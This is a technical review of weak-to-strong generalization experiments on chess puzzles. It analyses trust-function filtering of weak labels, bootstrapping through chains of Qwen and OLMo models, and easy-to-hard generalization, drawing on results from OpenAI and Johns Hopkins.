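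In side experiments with the Qwen teacher, a trust function had an AUC of only 0.74 when it used activations from the end of the question, before the teacher had written any of its move. With activations from the end of the move, the AUC was 0.96 on the same puzzles. The position alone therefore partly predicts whether the teacher will fail, but activations that also reflect the chosen move are much more informative. In another test, compressing the 1,024 numbers to 16 lowered the AUC only from 0.91 to 0.87.

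### Results for eight students

The study compares the trust function with three other ways of choosing 50,000 weak labels from the pool. Naive finetuning uses a random selection. "Output probability" keeps the moves to which the teacher gave the highest probability, adjusted for the length of the text. "Stated confidence" prompts the teacher for a confidence rating and keeps the labels with the highest ratings. The last column gives the strong ceiling, which is the accuracy after training on 50,000 correct labels. All figures are first-move accuracies in percent.

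| Teacher | Student | Naive | Output probability | Stated confidence | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
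| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The trust function improved on naive finetuning for every student, by 2.7 to 8.4 points, and beat both confidence measures in every case but one. For the OLMo students, however, selecting labels by the teacher's output probability gave most of the gain. It raised the largest student from 38.3% to 40.7%, and the trust function added only 0.8 points more. Selecting by output probability also requires no correct labels beyond those used to train the teacher.

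Selecting by output probability helped seven of the eight Johns Hopkins students. That does not necessarily make the result more favourable than OpenAI's, because the labels here were probably bad enough for OpenAI's filter to help too, and the students always received 50,000 puzzles, so filtering did not reduce their training data.

Four of the five Qwen students did better when trained on filtered weak labels than on correct ones, and the fifth scored within a point of its correct-label result. But the two larger OLMo students scored more than 11 points lower with filtered labels than with correct ones. For OLMo2-13B, filtering closed only 3.2 of the 16.2 points between naive finetuning and training on correct labels.

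Wrong labels can't account for much of the remaining gap, because about 93% of the labels in the filtered OLMo set were correct. If the teacher was about as accurate on the pool as on the test, filtering more than tripled the share of correct labels, but the student gained only 3.2 points. This is probably because the filter mostly keeps puzzles that a one-billion-parameter model can solve, so the student sees few examples of the harder ideas it could have learned. Training OLMo2-13B on the correct moves for the same filtered puzzles would test this, but the study ran that comparison only for Qwen.

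### Converting recovery into performance gap recovered

Uzunoğlu and colleagues summarize these results as recovery, which starts from the zero-shot score of zero, whereas PGR starts from the teacher's accuracy. For OLMo2-13B with naive finetuning:

recovery = 38.3 / 54.5 = 70%

PGR = (38.3 − 28.5) / (54.5 − 28.5) = 0.38

The table applies the same conversion to all eight students.

| Student | Recovery, naive | PGR, naive | Recovery, trust function | PGR, trust function |
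|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 92% | 0.67 | 99% | 0.97 |
| OLMo2-7B | 70% | 0.35 | 78% | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-13B | 70% | 0.38 | 76% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71% | 0.46 | 104% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 0.94 | 110% | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 0.68 | 98% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 0.89 | 103% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95% | 0.95 | 110% | 1.13 |

Converting to performance gap recovered (PGR) changes the OLMo results most, because the OLMo teacher's accuracy was already more than half of its largest students' ceiling accuracy. Measured by PGR, filtering recovered about half of the gap for the two larger OLMo students, rather than three quarters.

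Even these PGRs are probably too high. The teachers learned from 10,000 correct solutions and the ceiling models from 50,000, so part of the gap between them comes from the amount of training rather than model size. OLMo2-1B solved 28.5% of the puzzles as a teacher but 37.7% after training on 50,000 correct solutions, almost as many as OLMo2-13B solved after naive finetuning on the teacher's labels. OpenAI trained its chess supervisors on 50,000 puzzles, so its results are less likely to have this distortion.

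Part of every gain also comes from learning how to answer. When OLMo2-1B trained on unfiltered labels from an earlier version of itself, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 34.7%, although the student was no larger than its teacher. Some of this gain may come from averaging out errors, but extra practice at reading the piece list and writing a legal move is a simpler explanation.

With correct labels, Qwen3-4B solved 1.6% of the test puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, 4.0% after 5,000 and 28.4% after 10,000. This sudden rise would make sense if the model had to learn the format before it could show its chess ability. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from learning the format by training a copy of each student on random legal moves in the same format and using its score as the baseline.

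### Why filtered labels can beat correct ones

Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on correct ones. About 5% of the filtered labels were wrong according to the answer key, so label accuracy can't explain the advantage. The two training sets were the same size but contained different puzzles. The trust function favoured puzzles with lower Lichess ratings, while the correctly labelled set was unfiltered.

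Two further experiments help separate the effect of the puzzles from the effect of the moves. In one, the researchers sorted puzzles into rating bands and drew from each band at random until the set had the same spread of ratings as the filtered set. The labels were still the teacher's moves. In the other, they kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report these first-move accuracies, in percent:

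| Training puzzles | Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Matched to the filtered set by rating | Teacher's moves | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered | Teacher's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered | Correct moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random | Correct moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

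Easier puzzles account for most of the filter's gain over naive finetuning for the smallest student in the table, and for about a third of the gain for Qwen3-4B. For the two larger students, easier puzzles made results slightly worse. But the filter could be choosing puzzles that are easier for the models in ways the ratings don't measure.

Trained on correct moves for the filtered puzzles, Qwen3-14B solved 43.6%, 3.7 points more than when trained on correct moves for random puzzles. The choice of puzzles therefore explains nearly all of the filter's advantage over correct labels for this student. The same choice also helped Qwen3-1.7B, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about a point, so it does not reliably improve on a random set.

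The remaining difference comes from the moves themselves. Correcting the 4.73% of labels that were wrong according to the answer key slightly lowered accuracy for all four students. To find out why, the researchers had Stockfish compare those moves with the stored solutions, and it often rated the teacher's move higher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that 66.1% of the kept moves led to a winning mate, apparently counting only those that were wrong according to the key.

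Many of these are probably alternative checkmates in one-move puzzles. Lichess's only-move rule makes it harder to explain how the teacher's move could often be better than the stored one. The study does not report how long Stockfish searched, and a short search could misjudge either move. Still, the check shows that some labels marked wrong were good moves, so the true purity of the filtered set was somewhat higher than 95%.

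For each puzzle, the researchers also calculated how the numbers in the student's last layer would have to change to make the label more probable. These changes pointed in more similar directions for filtered puzzles than for any other selection, so each puzzle was less likely to undo what the student had learned from another, which could make training more efficient. However, any set of similar puzzles with similar solutions would produce the same pattern, so the pattern may result from the selection rather than be a separate reason for the gain.

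### Whether the advantage exceeds the noise

The choice of test puzzles is unlikely to explain the larger differences. The smallest accuracies in the study are multiples of about 0.0069%, which implies a test set of roughly 14,600 puzzles. With that many puzzles, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Four students, all Qwen models, did significantly better when trained on filtered labels than on correct ones. Three did significantly better with correct labels, and OLMo2-1B showed no clear difference.

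These tests do not cover variation between training runs, which seems to be larger. The study trained two students on sets of different sizes, with these results in percent:

| Training puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B, filtered | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | Qwen3-4B, filtered | Qwen3-4B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
| 25,000 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 50,000 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

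Doubling the number of correct labels from 25,000 to 50,000 lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 2.4 points. The difference between filtered and correct labels was equally inconsistent. With filtered labels, Qwen3-4B scored 1.8 points higher at 10,000 puzzles, 5.2 lower at 25,000 and 0.9 lower at 50,000.

Three of the four Qwen students that beat their ceilings did so by 2.4 points or less, which is within this range. Qwen3-14B's 4.2-point advantage is harder to dismiss, but repeated runs with different random seeds are needed to confirm it. A ceiling that falls when the model receives more correct data is also a poor estimate of what the model could achieve. Better training settings might raise the ceiling above 44.1%.

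### The accuracy of the Qwen teacher's labels

Surprisingly, a teacher that solved only 6.9% of the puzzles trained a student to solve 38.1% using unfiltered labels. If the teacher was equally inaccurate on the training pool, about 93% of those labels would have been wrong. The study does not report the teacher's accuracy on the pool, but several of its other figures suggest that accuracy there was much higher.

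One of them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the trust function's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better. If 6.9% of the labels were right, a trust function that gave every label a score of 0.069 would have a Brier score of 0.069 × 0.931 = 0.064. The reported Brier score is 0.113, nearly twice as high, even though this trust function separated right labels from wrong ones well.

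The trust function's calibration error seems too small to explain the discrepancy. Scores that are systematically too high or too low increase the Brier score, but these scores differed from the observed share of right labels by only 0.022 on average. An error of that size could raise the Brier score from 0.064 to about 0.086 at most.

A weaker trust function, trained on only 100 puzzles from the same teacher, gives a tighter limit. Its Brier score was 0.19 and its average calibration error was 0.05, so by the same reasoning, at least about 17% of the labels in its test set must have been right.

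If the scores for right and wrong labels, expressed as log-odds, follow bell curves of equal width, the reported AUC and Brier score give a rough estimate of the share of labels that were right. The estimate is a little under 40% for the Qwen teacher and about 25% for the OLMo teacher, though each calculation also has a second solution above 60%. The lower OLMo estimate is reasonably close to that teacher's test accuracy of 28.5%, so the OLMo figures are consistent with each other, but the Qwen figures are not.

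These estimates come from the sets on which the researchers evaluated the trust functions, but another experiment suggests something similar about the pool itself. The researchers used 3,000 puzzles with known solutions to find a score above which fewer than 10% of labels should be wrong. In the pool, 16.1% of labels scored above this threshold, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong, so at least 14.5% of all the labels in the pool were right. The researchers do not name the teacher in this test, but their other detailed chess analyses use Qwen3-0.6B.

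Qwen3-0.6B solved only 14.9% of puzzles after training on 50,000 correct solutions, so it would be strange if it really solved nearly 40% of ordinary puzzles after a short training run. The pool puzzles may have been easier than the test puzzles, or the researchers may have removed invalid answers or raised the share of correct labels. Any of these would explain the mismatch. The teacher's accuracy on the 50,000 randomly chosen labels would show how much the mismatch matters.

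Until then, the Qwen PGRs are provisional. They use 6.9% as the supervisor's accuracy. If the labels the student trained on were several times more accurate than that, the PGRs overstate how far the student outperformed its supervision. The OLMo results are a safer basis for judging the method, and there the filter left about half of the gap unclosed for the larger students.

### How many correct labels the filter needs

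The main trust functions for chess appear to have learned from 50,000 puzzles with known solutions, as many as in the student's whole training set, and the teacher needed another 10,000. That is not a small set, though Uzunoğlu and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that the trust scores come from "a small set of examples with known answers".

Anyone with that many solutions could train the student on them directly. These puzzles came from the same distribution as the rest, so the result should be close to the ceiling. OLMo2-13B would then solve about 54.5% of the test puzzles instead of 41.5%. The outperforming ratio from *Discrepancies are Virtue*, which compares the student with the same model trained on the available correct labels, would be about 0.76 for OLMo2-13B. It would be about 1.1 for Qwen3-14B, subject to the doubts about that model's ceiling.

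The method would be more useful if it needed fewer correct solutions. A trust function trained on 1,000 puzzles still had an AUC of 0.84, whereas Qwen3-4B solved fewer than 2% of the test puzzles after training directly on 1,000 correct labels. A filter that needs so few solutions could therefore be worth using even if it let more wrong labels through. The study did not train any students on labels chosen by such a filter, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain.

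The filter could also be worth using if it worked on problems for which nobody has answers. This is the case that matters for supervising a stronger system, but the chess experiment did not test it, since the trust function was trained on the same kind of puzzles that it later scored. When the researchers applied a trust function trained on chess to general-knowledge questions, its AUC fell to 0.556, barely better than guessing. A trust function trained on one large collection of multiple-choice questions averaged a much higher AUC of 0.92 on five others. Trust functions seem to carry over between sets of questions with the same format, but not from one kind of task to another.

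The mathematics experiments come closer to the intended use. The trust function was trained on one set of problems and then scored answers to a harder set. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the trust function had an AUC of 0.83, but only 69% of the answers it kept were correct. A comparable chess test would train the filter on puzzles below a certain rating and apply it to puzzles above that rating. This would show whether mistakes can be detected from the activations in positions harder than those with solutions the researchers had checked.

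Another method selects examples using the student's confidence instead of the teacher's activations. Liu et al. (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, first finetune the student on the weak labels, then retrain it on the examples where it is most confident. They report consistent improvements on tasks where a misleading feature often accompanies the right answer. In chess, such a feature might be an undefended piece that is usually, but not always, worth taking. This method needs no trust function, but a student that had already learned its teacher's systematic errors could be confident in the wrong moves.

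## Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size

Bootstrapping adds new teachers by passing the supervision through a chain of increasingly large models, whereas filtering changes which of the supervisor's labels reach the student.

1. Model 1, the original weak supervisor, labels a set of puzzles, and the somewhat larger model 2 trains on those labels.
2. Model 2 labels a new set of puzzles, and model 3 trains on them.
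3. The process repeats until it reaches the largest model.

In the basic version, only model 1 trains on correct solutions. Each step uses new puzzles so that no model labels puzzles it trained on.

Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping a long-standing idea in AI alignment and cite several proposals, including two by Paul Christiano. In bootstrapping, people would first align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one, and so on. In Christiano's version, the human supervisor stays involved throughout and judges better with each new assistant's help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method that builds training signals for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

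The chess chain is simpler than Christiano's idea because model 1 has no role after the first step and each teacher labels a puzzle with the move it would play. In a closer equivalent of his idea, each teacher would work through the opponent's replies before choosing a label, so that its labels were better than the moves it would play without this analysis.

### Why several small steps might beat one large one

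Suppose four models would solve 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% of the test puzzles after training on correct solutions. The smallest is the weak supervisor. Rearranging the PGR formula gives each student's accuracy:

student accuracy = teacher accuracy + PGR × (student's ceiling − teacher accuracy)

In the table, one jump from the smallest model to the largest has a PGR of 0.05, while three steps have a PGR of 0.4.

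| | Teacher | Student's ceiling | Gap in points | PGR | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 20% | 65% | 45 | 0.05 | 22.3% |
| Chain, step 1 | 20% | 35% | 15 | 0.4 | 26.0% |
| Chain, step 2 | 26.0% | 50% | 24 | 0.4 | 35.6% |
| Chain, step 3 | 35.6% | 65% | 29.4 | 0.4 | 47.4% |

The last model in the chain solves 47.4% of the puzzles, an overall PGR of 0.61. This assumes that PGR stays at 0.4 at every step, even though the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling nearly doubles from the first step to the last. The gap widens because each student learns some of its teacher's errors and so is below its ceiling when it becomes the next teacher. The third model, for example, would solve 50% of the puzzles if trained on correct solutions, but it solves only 35.6% in the chain.

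OpenAI's one-step results don't show whether PGR would stay as high in a chain. Every supervisor in those experiments had learned from correct solutions, so one close to its student in size was also fairly close in accuracy. After the first step of a chain, the teacher has learned from a weaker model's labels, so it can be much further behind its student in accuracy even when the two are close in size.

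The chain can still beat the single jump if PGR falls at each step. With PGRs of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15, for example, it ends at 37.0%. It is already ahead after one step, so it stays ahead as long as later students do no worse than their teachers. In OpenAI's chess results, though, a small student of the weakest supervisors solved about as many puzzles as a very large one, so most of a chain's advantage would have to come from the later steps.

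### OpenAI's three-step chains

Burns and colleagues tested three-step chains, with two intermediate models between the original supervisor and the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising in larger students instead of levelling off as it did under naive finetuning. PGR improved too, especially for the larger students. Bootstrapping was the best of OpenAI's methods for chess when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. The paper shows the size of the gain only in plots.

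The steps were small compared with the whole range, but each was still large. If three equal steps cover a factor of ten million in pretraining compute, each student has about 215 times its teacher's compute. More intermediate models would make the steps smaller, but errors could build up over more steps. OpenAI did not compare chains of different lengths.

Burns and colleagues explain the result by what they had found with naive finetuning. In chess, PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so several small steps should work better than one large one. PGR did not fall in this way on the language and chatbot tasks, so smaller steps had no such advantage there. Preliminary experiments fit this explanation, with only small gains on the language tasks and none on the chatbot task. Three kinds of task are limited evidence, but the larger gains for larger chess students also support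 the explanation.

The final student trained on 50,000 labels with either method, so extra training data for that student can't explain the improvement. But the whole chain used 150,000 unlabelled puzzles. A stricter comparison would train the large student directly on 150,000 labels from the original supervisor, though the additional labels might only teach it to copy that supervisor more closely. Unlabelled puzzles are also plentiful. Correct solutions are scarce, but bootstrapping needed no more of them than naive finetuning did.

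It is less clear how often bootstrapped students outperformed the large model with no puzzle training. Burns and colleagues don't say whether any of the students that fell below this zero-shot baseline were bootstrapped. If a bootstrapped student is still below its baseline, bootstrapping has only reduced the damage done by weak labels.

The zero-shot baseline matters for the intermediate models too. If one of them plays better before training on weak labels than after, its zero-shot moves would make better labels for the next model. Running the chain with those moves instead would show whether the original supervisor's labels contribute anything.

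Burns and colleagues think bootstrapping is worth investigating but doubt that this simple form would be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In OpenAI's announcement, they list it among several "signs of life".

### A chain from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B

The Johns Hopkins study tested bootstrapping with and without a trust function to filter the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B and used each student as the next teacher. They report these first-move accuracies, in percent:

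| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered labels, chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered labels, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered labels, directly from Qwen3-8B | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered labels, chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The study doesn't list the models in the chain. Qwen3-4B's results differ with and without chaining, so it probably wasn't the first student. Qwen3-1.7B is the obvious candidate for the first student, which would make four steps.

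Without filtering, chaining raised the accuracy of the largest student, Qwen3-14B, by only 1.0 point. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because naive finetuning had already brought the model within two points of its result with correct labels. The large gap between supervisor and student had therefore caused little loss for chaining to recover.

The models also span a narrow range of compute. Qwen3-14B has about 23 times the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B. Its pretraining used about 23 times the compute if both models were trained on the same amount of text, or about 540 times by EleutherAI's rule of thumb. The whole chain therefore spans a range roughly as wide as one of OpenAI's steps, or narrower.

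### Separating the chain from the filter and the extra labels

For Qwen3-14B, filtering alone added 6.0 points to the naive result and chaining alone added 1.0. Together they added 10.1 points, 3.1 more than the sum of their separate gains.

One possible reason is that a better teacher can supply harder puzzles. Filtered labels from Qwen3-0.6B were already about 95% correct, so later teachers had little room to improve the labels' accuracy. But the trust function tends to keep easy puzzles, and a stronger teacher should be reliable on a wider range of difficulty. Comparing the puzzle ratings of the filtered sets at each step would test this, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues published them only for Qwen3-0.6B.

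The direct run from Qwen3-8B separates the effect of a larger teacher from the effect of the chain. It reached 46.1%, so the larger teacher alone accounts for about half of the 4.1 points that chaining added to filtering. If the researchers prepared this teacher like the others, it had trained on only 10,000 puzzles, while the chain's version of Qwen3-8B had trained on 50,000. Some of the other 2.1 points could come from that additional training rather than from the chain.

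The chain's advantage over direct training on filtered labels grew from 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.1 for Qwen3-8B and 4.1 for Qwen3-14B. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this a snowballing effect. Their significance tests don't cover the chain, and other runs in the study suggest that differences of about two points can come from variation in training. The three gains are not independent, since a lucky run for Qwen3-8B would give Qwen3-14B a better teacher. Repeating the whole chain with different random seeds would show how reliable the pattern is.

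The filtered chain also received more correct solutions along the way. A trust function takes one teacher's activations as input, so each new teacher needs its own, trained on puzzles with known solutions. The study doesn't report how many puzzles each trust function was trained on. If each was trained on 50,000, as the main chess trust functions appear to have been, four steps would require 200,000 correct solutions, plus 10,000 to prepare the first teacher.

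Qwen3-14B's run with correct labels used only 50,000 correct solutions, fewer than the chain used, so the chain's 8.2-point lead over that run is not an equal comparison. A fairer test would train Qwen3-14B on as many correct solutions as the entire chain used. Alternatively, researchers could select labels at each step by the teacher's output probability, which requires no new solutions and would show whether filtered chains still improve when no one checks the later teachers' moves.

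### When gains build up and when errors do

Most theory of weak-to-strong generalization covers a single step, but some of it can be applied repeatedly. By Charikar and colleagues' theorem about predicting numbers, a student's error is at most its supervisor's error minus the misfit between their predictions. If the theorem's assumptions hold at every step, the misfits add up:

final student's error ≤ original supervisor's error − sum of the misfits

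Suppose four chess positions, A to D, are each worth one pawn to White. Model 2 can't tell A from B or C from D. Model 3 can't tell A from C or B from D. Each student fits its teacher's values as closely as it can, by averaging those values over the positions it can't tell apart.

| | A | B | C | D | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 8 |
| Model 2, trained on model 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
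| Model 3, trained on model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3, trained directly on model 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The chain removes the whole error because the two students average out different mistakes. If model 3 could distinguish all four positions, it would copy model 2's values exactly and the last step would not reduce the error. A larger model can often represent everything a smaller one can, so improvement in a real chain may have to come from something this theorem doesn't cover. For example, the student may already favour good moves from pretraining and stop training before it has learned all of its teacher's errors.

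*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the concern about training too long. Its bounds for a single step depend on how well the weak model generalizes, how well calibrated it is, and how closely the student fits the weak labels. In a chain, every student except the last also becomes a teacher, so training an intermediate model for too long harms both that model and the next one.

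Averaging also can't remove an error that affects every position in the same way, however many steps the chain has. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result for one step: when both the pretrained model and the weak labels are biased, training on a mixture of the two generally does not lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. A chain adds a new pretrained model at each step, which helps only if that model's biases differ from those in the labels it is trained on.

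Building a chain requires choosing how similar neighbouring models should be. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when they and their supervisors knew different things. They used supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion, and did not link the pairs into a chain. If models of nearly the same size tend to make the same mistakes, very small steps might add little. But small gaps worked better in OpenAI's chess experiments, so the best step size may lie somewhere in between.

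Experiments outside chess suggest ways to make repeated rounds more reliable. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a language model that writes its own training problems and checks them. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so only improvements that last across many batches carry over to the teacher. A better teacher gives more accurate guidance and lets fewer wrong examples into the next round.

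*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) also turns each student into a teacher, but it chooses the next examples from those where the student and an earlier teacher disagree. In chess, these would be puzzles where models 1 and 2 choose different moves. This set would focus on what model 2 has learned beyond its teacher, but it would also include model 2's new mistakes. A trust function could remove some of those mistakes.

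Gains can also be lost in later rounds of training. *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a model that had reached an average accuracy of 23.15% to teach a fresh copy of the original model, which reached only 19.44%. The paper also trained the improved model further, with a teacher that was a copy of the same model but could see reference solutions. The improved model's accuracy fell to 3.33%, and neither of the two students then trained on the damaged model regained the earlier level.

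These experiments reused one model instead of moving to larger ones, so no student had greater pretrained ability that could help it correct its teacher's mistakes. Students in a chess chain do have greater pretrained ability than their teachers, but errors from a failed training run could still pass to later models. Testing each model on 500 puzzles with known solutions before it labels the next set would reveal a collapse to 3% accuracy, but reliably detecting a loss of three or four percentage points would take several thousand puzzles.

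## Training on easy puzzles and testing on hard ones

A weak supervisor that labels every puzzle gives its student many wrong moves. In other cases, every label is correct, but labels exist only for the problems the supervisor can solve. Training on those labels helps with harder problems only if a model trained on correct answers to easy problems also does well on hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

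A weak supervisor can label puzzles of every difficulty or only easy ones. By the Elo formula, a person with a 1500 puzzle rating should solve about 91% of puzzles rated 1100, 50% of those rated 1500 and 9% of those rated 1900. If this person labels everything, the student gets mostly correct moves for easy puzzles and mostly wrong moves for hard ones. If the person labels only puzzles rated below 1100, over 90% of the labels are correct, but the student never trains on hard puzzles.

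Burns and colleagues are unsure which situation is more relevant to supervising stronger models. A human supervisor is probably more like the person who labels everything, because people often don't notice that a problem is too hard for them. A player who captures a piece and overlooks the trap has no reason to leave that puzzle out. The labels become an easy-to-hard training set only if someone can tell which answers are reliable and discards the rest. The Johns Hopkins trust function roughly does this when it favours easier puzzles.

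### OpenAI's rating caps

In OpenAI's 2023 study, Burns and colleagues finetuned models on the correct first moves of puzzles rated below a cap. They tried caps of 800, 900, 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one capped at 800, which had 25,000. They also trained models on puzzles of all ratings. For a more detailed comparison with the caps of 900 and 1200, they trained models only on hard puzzles, which they defined as those rated above 2000.

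The models trained on easy puzzles beat their zero-shot baselines on average across all test puzzles, even with the rating cap at 800. They also generalized from easy to hard puzzles, improving on puzzles rated above those in the training set, often at 1500 or higher. Someone with a puzzle rating of 900 should solve a puzzle rated 1500 only about 3% of the time, so a supervisor could improve a model on puzzles the supervisor would nearly always fail.

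On puzzles rated above 2000, however, the models did about as well as with no training, or slightly worse. The overall average hides this because it mixes hard puzzles with many easier ones, as in this invented example:

| Puzzle rating | Share of test puzzles | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy after training on easy puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| 1200 to 2000 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
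| Above 2000 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 38.0% | 51.6% |

Average accuracy rises by 13.6 points, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of puzzles falls by 2. A real supervisor without answers to the hard puzzles would be even more likely to miss this drop, because they could score only the easy puzzles, where accuracy rises by 25 points.

For some models, the slight drop may be noise. If a fifth of OpenAI's 5,000 test puzzles were rated above 2000, an accuracy of 20% on them would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The lack of improvement matters more, and it has at least two possible explanations.

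One possible explanation is that the models learned habits that suit easy puzzles. OpenAI's example of an easy puzzle starts with a queen capture that gives check, and its example of a hard one starts with a quiet queen move. A model trained only on easy puzzles may play checks and captures too readily. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the model plays such moves in hard puzzles before and after training.

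Alternatively, the models may have had little further ability on hard puzzles for any training to bring out. The models trained on hard puzzles help distinguish these explanations. If training on hard puzzles raises accuracy on puzzles rated above 2000 from 20% to 35%, while training on easy ones leaves it at 20%, the choice of training puzzles is the cause. If both leave it near 20%, the limit lies in the model or the training method. OpenAI published this comparison only as plots, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

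OpenAI's results on language tasks were more encouraging but harder to interpret. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues rated a question's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it correctly and consistently. Large models trained only on easy questions often performed well, though adding harder questions generally raised accuracy. These accuracies cover the whole test set, so like the chess average, they could hide a failure on the hardest questions.

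In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and turned many such comparisons into Elo difficulty scores. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized very well. Burns and colleagues warn that errors in the scores could have inflated this result, because students would have trained on any hard questions mislabelled as easy.

### Giving a network more steps on harder puzzles

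OpenAI's dataset came from earlier research on whether a network can solve harder problems by computing for longer. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of network, both trained from scratch. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can add repetitions, or iterations, after training. Ideally, the recurrent network learns one step of a general procedure and can repeat that step more times on harder problems.

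The chess networks read the board as a grid and gave each square a confidence score, and the two highest-scoring squares defined the move. In one example, a recurrent network gave every square the same score after its first iteration. By the fifteenth, the scores favoured a queen check on h2 and several moves by a rook on d8. Later iterations narrowed the choice to the rook, then to its destination.

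Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 rated above that. On new puzzles from the easy range, the recurrent networks solved 92% and the feed-forward networks 84%. The recurrent networks also did better on the harder puzzles, and extra iterations helped, but the researchers call the gains in chess modest. The gains were larger on mazes. Networks trained on small mazes solved about half of the larger ones with the 20 iterations used in training, and over 70% with five more.

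*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) made two changes to the recurrent networks. The first, recall, feeds the original problem back into the network at every iteration so that the network can't lose it. The second, progressive training, starts some training runs from a partly computed solution and teaches the network to improve it. Training used the 600,000 easiest puzzles and at most 30 iterations. The table shows the networks' accuracy on new puzzles from that range and on the next 100,000 in order of difficulty.

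| Network | New easy puzzles | Next 100,000 puzzles | Iterations at best result on the next 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 83.2% | 61.2% | Fixed depth |
| Recurrent | 92.9% | 78.8% | 32 |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 94.2% | 82.3% | 43 |
| Recurrent, recall | 94.2% | 82.1% | 29 |
| Recurrent, both changes | 94.2% | 82.7% | 57 |

Accuracy fell by 22 points between the two sets for the feed-forward networks and by only 11.5 for the recurrent networks with both changes. These networks had no previous training on chess, so any skill they showed on the harder puzzles came from training on the easy ones. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had already learned from chess games.

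The table gives little support to the idea that harder puzzles need more iterations. The plain recurrent networks did best after 32 iterations, almost the same number as in training. The networks with both changes did best after 57, but they were only 0.6 points more accurate than the networks with recall alone, which peaked at 29. Most of the advantage over feed-forward networks therefore seems to come from reusing the same layers, not from computing for longer at test time. The main benefit of combining the changes was that accuracy stayed stable, while the other recurrent networks became much less accurate after about 70 iterations.

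The comparison with feed-forward networks also has a weakness. Bansal and colleagues set out to exclude any network that solved less than 99% of its training puzzles, which removed about half of the chess networks. Yet the feed-forward networks in their results averaged only 96.9% on the training puzzles. These networks may therefore do worse on harder puzzles partly because they learned the easy ones less well.

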